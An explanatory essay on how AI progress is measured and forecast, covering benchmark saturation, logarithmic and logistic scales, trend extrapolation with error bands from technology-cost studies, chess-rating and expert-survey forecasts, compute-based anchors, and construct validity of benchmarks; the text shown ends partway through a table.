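# Measuring AI progress, and why extrapolation depends on it

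## Basic terms and the origins of the question

Researchers who study AI progress track what AI systems can do, what people spend on building and running them, and how both change over time. Companies, governments and safety researchers use this record to plan. Many of them also extrapolate from it by fitting a curve to past results and using the curve to predict what systems will do at a later date.

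Most of the AI systems discussed here are *models*, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly changes these numbers until the model predicts text well or solves the tasks its makers care about. To compare models, researchers run them on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The *score* is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Eventually the best models get nearly everything right, and researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. They call this *saturation*. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020) were largely useless for comparing models by the time of GPT-4 in 2023. Someone then builds a harder benchmark, but its scores can't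 be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, complains that this leaves no common scale for drawing a long-term trend line.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is done once. *Inference compute* is the number used each time the model answers. Inference compute got much more attention from 2024 on, when developers began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The same model will often score higher with more inference compute, without further training, so a score applies to a model with a particular allowance of inference compute.

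### Speeding up or slowing down?

Nobody can say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down without first specifying what they are measuring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures. One was a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number per model. Another was the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs for it) at which a model succeeds half the time. The other two summarised results in mathematics and on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results not used in the fitting.

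Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures. The best fit across these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. That may reflect the test's conditions, since models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It may also reflect a lack of data, since the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and a change in slope could easily go undetected. Epoch AI warns against reading much into the headline result. The three accelerating measures lean on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on the outcome.

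Around the same time, Pachocki told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He did not say by what measure. One candidate is *perplexity*, which OpenAI has tracked for years and which he discussed in his November post. It measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text held back from training, and lower is better. On the company's main evaluation set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its newest models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply. Epoch AI's capability index had already risen from 122 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5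 before that fall, according to figures republished by the research group Globaia.

So the same company's models showed no progress on perplexity but rapid progress on another measure. Mowshowitz argues that perplexity only reflects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the gains of 2023 to 2025 came from what developers did to the model afterwards. That seems right, though the lack of progress on perplexity may be partly an artefact of changes in how OpenAI split text into tokens during those years. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures do not correct for this.

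In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data from the developer Anthropic to estimate that the company's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Five days later, by contrast, a Stanford panel of twelve experts concluded that building ever larger models was running into limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in company returns, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*.

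Most of this conflict arises because METR and the panel were assessing different things. METR was estimating how fast one company's models improve at well-specified tasks, while the panel was writing largely about money. A model can improve quickly while its buyers earn nothing from it. No choice of definition will settle the rest of the conflict. The panel thinks developers are running short of fresh high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models costs too much. METR saw no convincing evidence that either would hold Anthropic back within twelve months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

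Revenue is another measure of AI progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that it was accelerating across the leading developers, but mainly because of a one-time effect, Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

### Logarithms and the S-shaped curve

People who agree on a measure can still disagree about whether progress is speeding up, because the answer depends on the scale. Suppose the best model can handle tasks that take a person 1 minute, and in the following three years 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 minutes, so progress is accelerating when counted in minutes, but it is steady when counted in doublings, because the task length doubles once each year.

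Counting doublings is the same as taking a logarithm in base 2. The logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise the base to get that number. Charts more often use base 10, where 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3 and are equally spaced on the axis. On such a chart, exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, appears as a straight line. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting its curves, so the acceleration it found on that measure means that the doublings began to come faster. A plot of the same horizons in plain hours would bend upward even if the doubling time had never changed.

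Benchmark scores bend for another reason: they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The usual way to describe this is the *logistic function*,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the chance of success on a task, e is about 2.718, and x stands for how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the task. Let ability rise by two units a year, with no change of pace:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
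| x | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The score gains 10 points, then 38, then 38 again, then 10. A newspaper following this benchmark would have wrongly reported a breakthrough in year three and a plateau in year five. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likewise argues that a score flattening just below 100% does not prove that the ability behind it has stopped growing. Near the top, small differences in score can also reflect large differences in ability. Going from 98.2% to 99.3% takes one unit of x, the same as going from 50% to 73%. On a test of 200 questions, the increase from 98.2% to 99.3% is only about two more right answers, which could be due to chance.

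The table depends on the model's assumption that two units of x mean the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The scores alone cannot confirm this.

### Measuring, modelling, forecasting

There are two broad ways to forecast AI progress. *Statistical forecasting* derives a prediction from data by an explicit procedure, most commonly trend extrapolation. *Judgmental forecasting* collects people's opinions through surveys, interviews, prediction markets or tournaments. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives a famous example of successful statistical forecasting. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 on, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess suited extrapolation unusually well because players and programs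 share one rating scale, and there were thirty years of data on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no metric for something like general machine intelligence, which most surveys of experts had asked about.

In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the politics and institutions around advanced AI. A short section, "Assessing AI Progress", covers measuring, modelling and forecasting progress, in that order.

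Under measuring, Dafoe asks how to quantify the inputs to AI research (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and which capabilities are worth tracking. Modelling means finding the relationship between those inputs and later performance, which Miles Brundage had also explored in 2016. The simplest model is a robust trend in a single input, provided that the trend can credibly continue and that someone can say what the input implies for outcomes that matter. Forecasting, the last step, combines these measurements and models with expert judgment.

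The agenda consists mostly of questions, and Dafoe does not argue at length for their order, but his examples show why measurement has to come early. He cites one estimate that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every three to five years, and another that the total compute used to train leading systems was doubling every 3.5 months. Both are trends in "compute", but the second is at least ten times as fast, and a forecaster who picked the wrong one would be off by decades.

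A forecast from November 2026 went through all three steps. The measurement came from METR, which reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. The forecasting group AI Futures Project used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) to work out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Its members then judged, all things considered, that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

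The result depended heavily on the modelling step. If the speed-up was a single jump and the new pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate, according to Globaia's summary. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model gives four to five years' worth. METR's measurement is consistent with both scenarios. The result also relied on judgment well before the last step, since the 80% was METR's own rough guess.

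### What forecasters said they needed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to know which problems people in the field thought most pressing. They used the *Delphi technique*, which gathers expert opinion in rounds and shows participants a summary of each other's answers between rounds. They invited 32 experts, mostly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants listed the questions and methods they thought researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged the answers into one list and sent it back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

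Gruetzemacher and colleagues call how best to evaluate overall AI progress "perhaps the most important and most challenging question" in forecasting AI progress. This is their own judgment, though later writers could easily mistake it for the panel's. The raters gave the question 3.93 for importance, only slightly above the average of 3.83 for all questions, and scored more than a dozen others higher. The question of how to validate forecasts scored highest, at 4.62. The raters did agree that evaluating overall progress is hard, giving it 3.0 for feasibility against an average of 3.35.

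These gaps are all weak evidence. Eleven people rated the question about overall progress, and they disagreed enough that the average could easily be off by a third of a point. Some other questions got only seven or eight ratings, and the sample included only experts who chose to reply. The study does document well where people working on forecasts saw the difficulty. Extrapolation scored well as a method, with 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the difficulty is finding an indicator that has enough data and also signals something decision makers care about.

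*Item response theory* is a set of statistical methods, developed for testing people, that estimate ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. Only two participants rated its importance, and both gave it a low score of 3. The paper's introduction states that the methods of psychometrics, the science of mental testing, do not apply to AI progress. Six years later, however, Epoch AI used item response theory to build two of its four measures.

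Researchers measure AI progress far more now than in 2020, when the same paper described a single conference workshop as the first concerted effort on the problem. Epoch AI (2026) counted over a hundred of its own publications in 2025, and its capability index draws on more than fifty benchmarks. Developers have also started to measure themselves. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that the share of research tasks its coding agents complete, among those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Outsiders can check little of what developers report. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

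The new measurements do not always match the old ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete at 80% reliability with OpenAI's internal records of real work. The benchmark figure was 33 times as long. Part of that gap may come from how people use the tools, since researchers probably assign harder and vaguer jobs as their agents improve, which would keep the success rate down. But this seems unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold difference.

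## Why extrapolation depends on a measured past

The case for measuring AI progress before extrapolating it has five premises:

1. The forecaster has past values to extend.
2. They are all values of one quantity.
3. The target lies on the same scale as those values.
4. The past pattern will continue until the target.
5. Past variation indicates how large the forecast's error could be.

Extrapolation needs past values of a single quantity, because without them there is no trend. However well a curve fits those values, it can't predict when a target measured on a different scale will be reached. Extrapolation also assumes that the trend will continue, which no measurement of the past can settle. A forecaster who can't estimate the error can still produce a date, but won't know how much to trust it.

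A field can have many tests and still lack a record of past results. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) argues that most work on evaluating AI is *static*, meaning that it measures how well a system does on some task at one moment. Principled extrapolation needs a *dynamic* account, which relates performance to time or to the effort researchers put in. A single test result doesn't establish a rate of progress, because a line of any slope can be drawn through one point.

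Repeating the test every year shows how performance changes over time only if the conditions, including hardware and human help, stay fixed. Brundage distinguishes the best result on an ordinary consumer computer from the best on the world's largest cluster, and prefers to speak of "states of the art" in the plural. If a graduate student had to tune last year's system by hand for each task, and this year's system gets the same score without tuning, there has been progress that the scores don't show.

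People who forecast other technologies have the same problem. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs for 62 technologies and included a series only if its functional unit stayed the same throughout. They concede that a transistor on a modern chip may still perform quite differently from the separate component sold decades ago. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast electricity, for which a kilowatt-hour is a fairly good unit, with televisions, which have improved so much that price alone is a poor measure of progress. They kept the doubtful series because dropping them all would have left very little data.

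### Chess ratings and the distance to human level

Chess met the first three premises about as well as anything in AI has. Figures from the time reproduce Russell and Norvig's prediction that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) put the best program at just over 2,000 points in 1979 and their own machine, Deep Thought, at 2,552 in 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. Their article implies a record rating for Kasparov of about 2,900. At that rate, closing the remaining 350 points would take seven years, until 1997.

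Small mismatches of scale matter even here. Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a 1996 interview, gives Kasparov's rating as 2,800. Mixing two federations' rating lists could easily produce a difference of 100 points, which would move the date by two years.

Hsu and colleagues expected to win much sooner, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They extrapolated from the machine's speed instead of the rating record. Programs had gained about 200 rating points for each extra half-move (one player's turn) of search depth, and each half-move multiplied the number of positions to examine by about six. The next machine was supposed to be a thousand times faster. Searching four half-moves deeper would mean examining about 1,300 times as many positions, so the extra speed would add almost four half-moves, or nearly 800 points, and raise the machine's rating to about 3,400.

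Kasparov beat that machine's eventual successor, Deep Blue, by 4 games to 2 in February 1996. In the interview, project manager Chung-Jen Tan said the work had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, recalled that the team had hedged its forecast with the words "if present trends continue". Those trends seem not to have continued. Campbell spoke of 100 million positions a second, about 130 times Deep Thought's speed. By the team's own rule, that should have meant a rating well above 3,000, but Tan said they had aimed for about 2,800 and come close. So the hardware was late, and added speed was probably improving play less than it had before.

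Whether the forecast was right about 1997 also depends on the test used. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match that year, but as the research group AI Impacts points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, this does not imply that it had a higher rating than he did. By the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best machine rating passed the best human rating only in 2006. That crossing is the natural test of a forecast made by extending a line through ratings, and by that test the forecast was nine years early.

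Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research, tried to extrapolate where no rating scale existed. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he asked people with twenty years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. His own guess was 5 to 10%, and the first colleagues he asked roughly agreed and had noticed no acceleration. At 5 to 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving 180 to 380 to go. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries.

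Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017. They ranged from less than 0.5%, for explanations that humans can understand, to 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings, who worked on constraint satisfaction, said his field had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it at the start of the period, so that nobody could later pick out the areas that happened to do well. This was sensible, but it doesn't fix the main fault.

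Hanson's method breaks the second premise, that the values belong to one quantity. Human level is 100% by definition, so the target appears to be on the scale, but nobody has defined what 1% is. Suppose some ability starts at 1, doubles every two years, and reaches human level at 1,024 after 20 years. After ten years it stands at 32, and two people can describe that progress accurately but get different forecasts. Someone who counts plain units will find that the field has covered 31 of 1,023, or 3%, and extrapolate to 330 years in total. Someone who counts doublings will find that it has covered 5 of 10, or 50%, and extrapolate to the correct 20 years.

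Hanson's respondents could have used either way of counting, or some third way. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's answers and to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers:

| Who answered | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample (about 15 people) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers (107) | 36 |
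| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field (69) | 24 |

Acceleration may explain some of the spread, since people with long careers are averaging over earlier decades when progress was slower. But answers about machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to human-level ability, while answers about a narrow subfield implied 44. This is odd if human-level ability in the whole field includes human-level ability in its subfields.

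The premise that the pattern will continue is doubtful too. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over Hanson's twenty years. If "current rates of progress" include that growth, continuing them for another 372 years would multiply computing power by about 10^56, which is physically absurd.

The answers also look wrong in hindsight. In 2013 Claire Cardie gave a figure of 20% for natural language processing, which implies another eighty years of work, yet language models already translate, summarise and answer questions at or above the level of most people. Cardie may have underrated the progress made by 2013, or the field may have sped up afterwards. Nobody recorded what the 20% consisted of, so we cannot tell which happened or use this error to estimate how wrong the next such forecast will be.

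### How past data yield an error band

Where a record exists, a forecaster can find out how wrong a method tends to be by *hindcasting*, which means fitting the method to the data available in some past year, forecasting the years that followed, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Nagy and colleagues did this for their 62 technologies with six formulas. The best known are Moore's law (in its general form, cost falls exponentially with time) and Wright's law (cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced).

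Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to separate because production usually grew exponentially, so time and cumulative production rose together. Nagy and colleagues dropped one of the six formulas, a combination of both laws by the economist William Nordhaus. It fitted the past well but forecast badly, as formulas with too many adjustable parameters often do. For the other five, error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up by Lafond and others, found that Moore's and Wright's laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using cumulative production instead of time would not have corrected many bad forecasts.

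The errors also grow as forecasts look further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The range grew from a factor of two on either side of the forecast to a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this widening. They let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and assumed that each year

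y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock,

where μ is the technology's steady rate of change and the shock is a random number with mean zero and variance K². Shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Two things then go wrong.

The τ future shocks are unpredictable, and together they contribute a variance of τK². The estimate of μ is off as well. As an average of m noisy changes it has variance K²/m, and extending it τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

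error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For a forecast five years ahead from five yearly changes, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10. With twenty yearly changes it is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25. These figures assume that the forecaster knows K. In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, and the average squared error relative to the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the figure for five changes to 20, but raises the figure for twenty changes only to about 7. With three changes or fewer, the formula gives no finite answer.

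| Years ahead (τ) | m = 5, K known | m = 5, K estimated | m = 20, K known | m = 20, K estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 6.25 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 15 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 | 40 | 44.7 |

Farmer and Lafond estimate K = 0.15 for solar modules. The typical error, in logarithms, is K times the square root of the table's entry. With this K, a forecast five years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 2.0 with five yearly changes on record and about 1.5 with twenty.

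Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each from five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what the formula gives, even with K estimated. This appears to be because shocks persist, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Allowing for that brought the predicted errors close to the observed ones. Using longer records reduced the errors roughly as expected, at least up to sixteen yearly changes, the most that enough of the series could supply.

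The test makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. A forecaster working partway through that period couldn't have known which ones to remove.

In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a problem for forecasting AI. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If a quantity that doubles every year (a rate of 0.69 in logarithms) followed the same relation, K would be about 0.55, and a five-year forecast from five yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of more than ten. The trend predicts only a 32-fold rise over those five years. This is an illustration and not an error band for any AI forecast, because nobody has established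 that AI capabilities behave like the cost of memory chips or polyester.

Short records also make trends harder to estimate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Testing a new model every week does not make up for the short record, because in Farmer and Lafond's model the estimate of the trend, μ, depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Extra measurements in between improve the estimate of the noise, but only a longer record improves the estimate of the trend.

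### When two curves fit the same past

An error band from hindcasting accounts for the kinds of breaks in trend that past technologies went through, but not for kinds that the record does not contain. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compares METR's exponential curve for the time horizon with an S-shaped alternative that treats base models and reasoning as separate components. The two projections are similar until about July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps steepening and the alternative levels off.

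There were so few models to fit that the comparison could test the curves only on the data used to fit them, and Nordhaus's formula illustrates how little a good fit of that kind proves. The disagreement is over whether developers will find another advance as large as reasoning. METR's November estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against a plateau, though it covers one company and uses a different measure.

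*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly extrapolates a capability index. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so three more years should add about 1.65 units and bring the index to roughly 4.4 by October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive and warns that it could be wrong if whatever drives the trend changes, as a forecast made just before reasoning models arrived would have been.

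Some trends persist partly because people plan around them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Moore's law predicted the number of transistors on a chip so well that the semiconductor industry adopted it in its official technology roadmap. The roadmap then gave companies a schedule to meet.

### Forecasts made without measured capability

Several well-known forecasts of advanced AI use no record of what AI systems could do, so they appear to be counterexamples to the claim that extrapolation depends on a measured past.

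Expert surveys are the most common way to forecast AI progress without extrapolating. Much of what people want to forecast, such as AI that can do any job, has no agreed metric, and researchers often know about promising results long before they show up in benchmark scores. Experts can also account for coming changes that aren't reflected in past data. Farmer and Lafond prefer statistics but still recommend using expert judgment alongside them. They note, however, that for several decades expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

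Surveys are weak because each respondent extrapolates privately from an unrecorded past. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson distrusts researchers' fifty-year timescales because rewording the question changes the answers. Sarma and colleagues give an extreme case from the most recent large survey, where the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, which accounts for part of the 69-year gap. Different framings of the same definition can still shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey taken only a year before.

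Surveys can produce forecasts without measured progress, but we need measurements to tell whether to trust those forecasts. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI and two partner groups, reviews a set of such predictions, which is possible only if someone measures what happened. Long-range surveys have no comparable review yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps.

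Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach in 2021. He asked how likely human-level AI should seem to someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build it and that they had not yet succeeded. He treated each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial that could have succeeded. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, then after n failures the chance in the next year is 1 in (300 + n). After 70 failures, the chance of success is 1 in 370 in the next year and 20/389, or about 5%, within the next twenty years.

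This version uses no measure of capability except the observation that nobody has succeeded. Progress short of success therefore doesn't affect the forecast, which would be the same if the best system in 2026 were still a 1970s chess program. Davidson offered the method as a starting point to combine with other evidence, which is how it makes most sense. He also ran versions in which a trial is a certain amount of research effort or computing power instead of a year. Those versions do rely on past measurements, but of inputs rather than capability.

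Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* report, also for Open Philanthropy, relies much more heavily on inputs. At the time, training compute had a long record in a fixed unit, and no capability measure had a comparable record. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the method in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimates how much computation a human brain performs, and then how much training compute it would take, with the methods of the time, to produce a neural network that performs as much. She reduces the training figure over time as algorithms improve, and estimates the year in which developers will be able to afford that much compute.

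Compute works very well as a single quantity with past values. The third premise is the problem, because the target is an ability, not a number of operations. Forecasters have to estimate how much compute that ability requires, and there is no data from human-level AI systems to check the estimate against. If affordable compute grows tenfold every two years, each factor of ten by which the estimate is too high makes the forecast date two years too late. An estimate that is a million times too high makes it twelve years too late, however accurately the growth is measured.

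Something like this seems to have happened with Cotra's bio anchors report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander judges that the report's premises were impressively accurate and its conclusion about twenty years too late. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute required was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That seems a fair criticism of the estimate, but the builders of Deep Thought also got their forecast wrong, even with decades of data relating computation to chess strength.

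Erdil (2025) makes the most direct argument against extrapolating from capabilities in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI. He accepts that past trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He objects to relying on them for tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly, and he expects most of the future economic gains to come from these tasks. He reproduces a table from a 2016 magazine article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation, which were all prominent by 2025.

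Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu took the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.7%. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for "LLMs, but better" but poor for whatever AI will be in ten years.

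But Acemoglu's calculation contains no trend in capability. It uses a fixed list of the tasks within reach of AI at one moment, so it is static in Brundage's sense. Several of Erdil's other examples are also static, such as a 2013 study's prediction that computers would remain limited to tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. These examples are good evidence against assuming that AI will not change in kind, but weaker evidence against extending a measured trend.

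Erdil's point about tasks with scores near zero is harder to answer. Take the logistic function again, with ability rising by two units a year, and a benchmark of 200 tasks that starts out far too hard:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −10 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Expected tasks solved, of 200 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 4 | 24 | 100 |

For the first three years, the best system will most likely solve one task or none. A forecaster who extends that record will predict no progress for decades, and three years later the score will be 50%. Ability will have risen steadily the whole time, but the early scores will have been too low to show it. Easier tasks of the same kind might have revealed the trend, if anyone had known which tasks those were.

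For such tasks Erdil would reason from the human brain. It runs on about 10^15 operations a second and learns over thirty years, so about 10^24 operations of training must be enough, given the right learning algorithm. Developers passed that amount around 2023 but still lack the algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations of search. Erdil estimates that people have used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations so far, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He spreads the probability of success evenly over the remaining powers of ten. Starting from 10^30, fifteen remain, and the expected growth covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance by 2030. He halves this to allow for errors in his model, but says the true chance should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run an AI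 system.

This avoids measured capability almost entirely, but the thousandfold growth is itself an extrapolation of computing power. The even spread is also a choice. A forecaster who thinks people search for algorithms far more efficiently than evolution did would put more probability on the first few powers of ten and get a much higher chance by 2030 from the same inputs.

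## What counts as progress: tasks, abilities and resources used

Erdil's doubt was about tasks that AI cannot do yet. A forecaster can learn little about those from scores on today's tasks, unless the scores reflect an ability that carries over to other tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, separates *task-oriented* evaluation, which measures how well a system does a particular task, from *ability-oriented* evaluation, which measures a property that would help it with many tasks, including ones nobody prepared it for.

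In task-oriented evaluation the tester picks a set of problems M, gives each problem μ a weight p(μ), and averages the system's results:

Φ = Σ p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)].

Here π is the system and R(π, μ) is its score on problem μ. E stands for the expected value, since chance may affect the score, and Σ for the sum over all problems in M. The weights add up to 1.

The weights can decide which system scores higher. Say system A solves 90% of translation problems and 30% of scheduling problems, while system B solves 60% of both. With equal weights they tie at 60%. If translation makes up 70% of the work, A wins 72% to 60%, and if it makes up 30%, A loses 48% to 60%. An office that wants to automate its own work can count how often each kind of problem comes up, but nobody can do that for intelligence in general.

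Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Testers can observe performance on a task directly, but they have to infer an ability.

The history of AI looks different depending on whether one tracks tasks, abilities or resources. According to Hernández-Orallo, machines surpassed people at calculation in the nineteenth century, read printed characters in the 1970s, and won at chess in the 1990s and at television quizzes in the 2010s. That is impressive progress if one counts tasks. But each success came from a different machine, and its designers had built in much of the skill. He thinks it fair to say that the research team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer, defeated Kasparov. Chess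 ratings gave a good trend line only for chess. In 2014 he concluded that no existing form of evaluation could show whether AI systems were more intelligent than those of earlier decades.

A single language model now translates, answers quiz questions and writes programs. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, uses Hernández-Orallo's distinction to argue that such general systems need ability-oriented evaluation, because isolated successes are poor predictors of behaviour outside the test.

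Tests made for people don't reliably show which abilities a machine has. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of less than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It contained separate routines for kinds of question they had seen beforehand, and they said clearly that it was not intelligent. Psychologists have spent a century working out which abilities such questions test, but they have studied only humans. A machine may use something other than reasoning to answer a question that people answer by reasoning.

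### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the property the test is meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, with *criteria*, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a textbook. A claim needs more support the further it goes beyond the test. In the paper's example, a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it could also do textbook linear algebra. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adapting to new situations.

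Salaudeen and colleagues offer a framework with case studies rather than an audit, and they object to discarding every benchmark that doesn't measure what its name suggests. A test that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim. Likewise, forecasters can use a trend in Olympiad accuracy as long as they are forecasting Olympiad accuracy.

Psychologists check construct validity partly through correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should broadly agree with each other (*convergent validity*), and that the correlations should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other constructs (*discriminant validity*). The second condition is probably harder to meet for language models. A larger model tends to be better at most things, so its mathematics and history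 scores will rise together whether or not the tests isolate mathematical ability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) audited 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was supposed to measure.

| What the reviewers found | Share of papers |
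|---|---|
| Defined the property being measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
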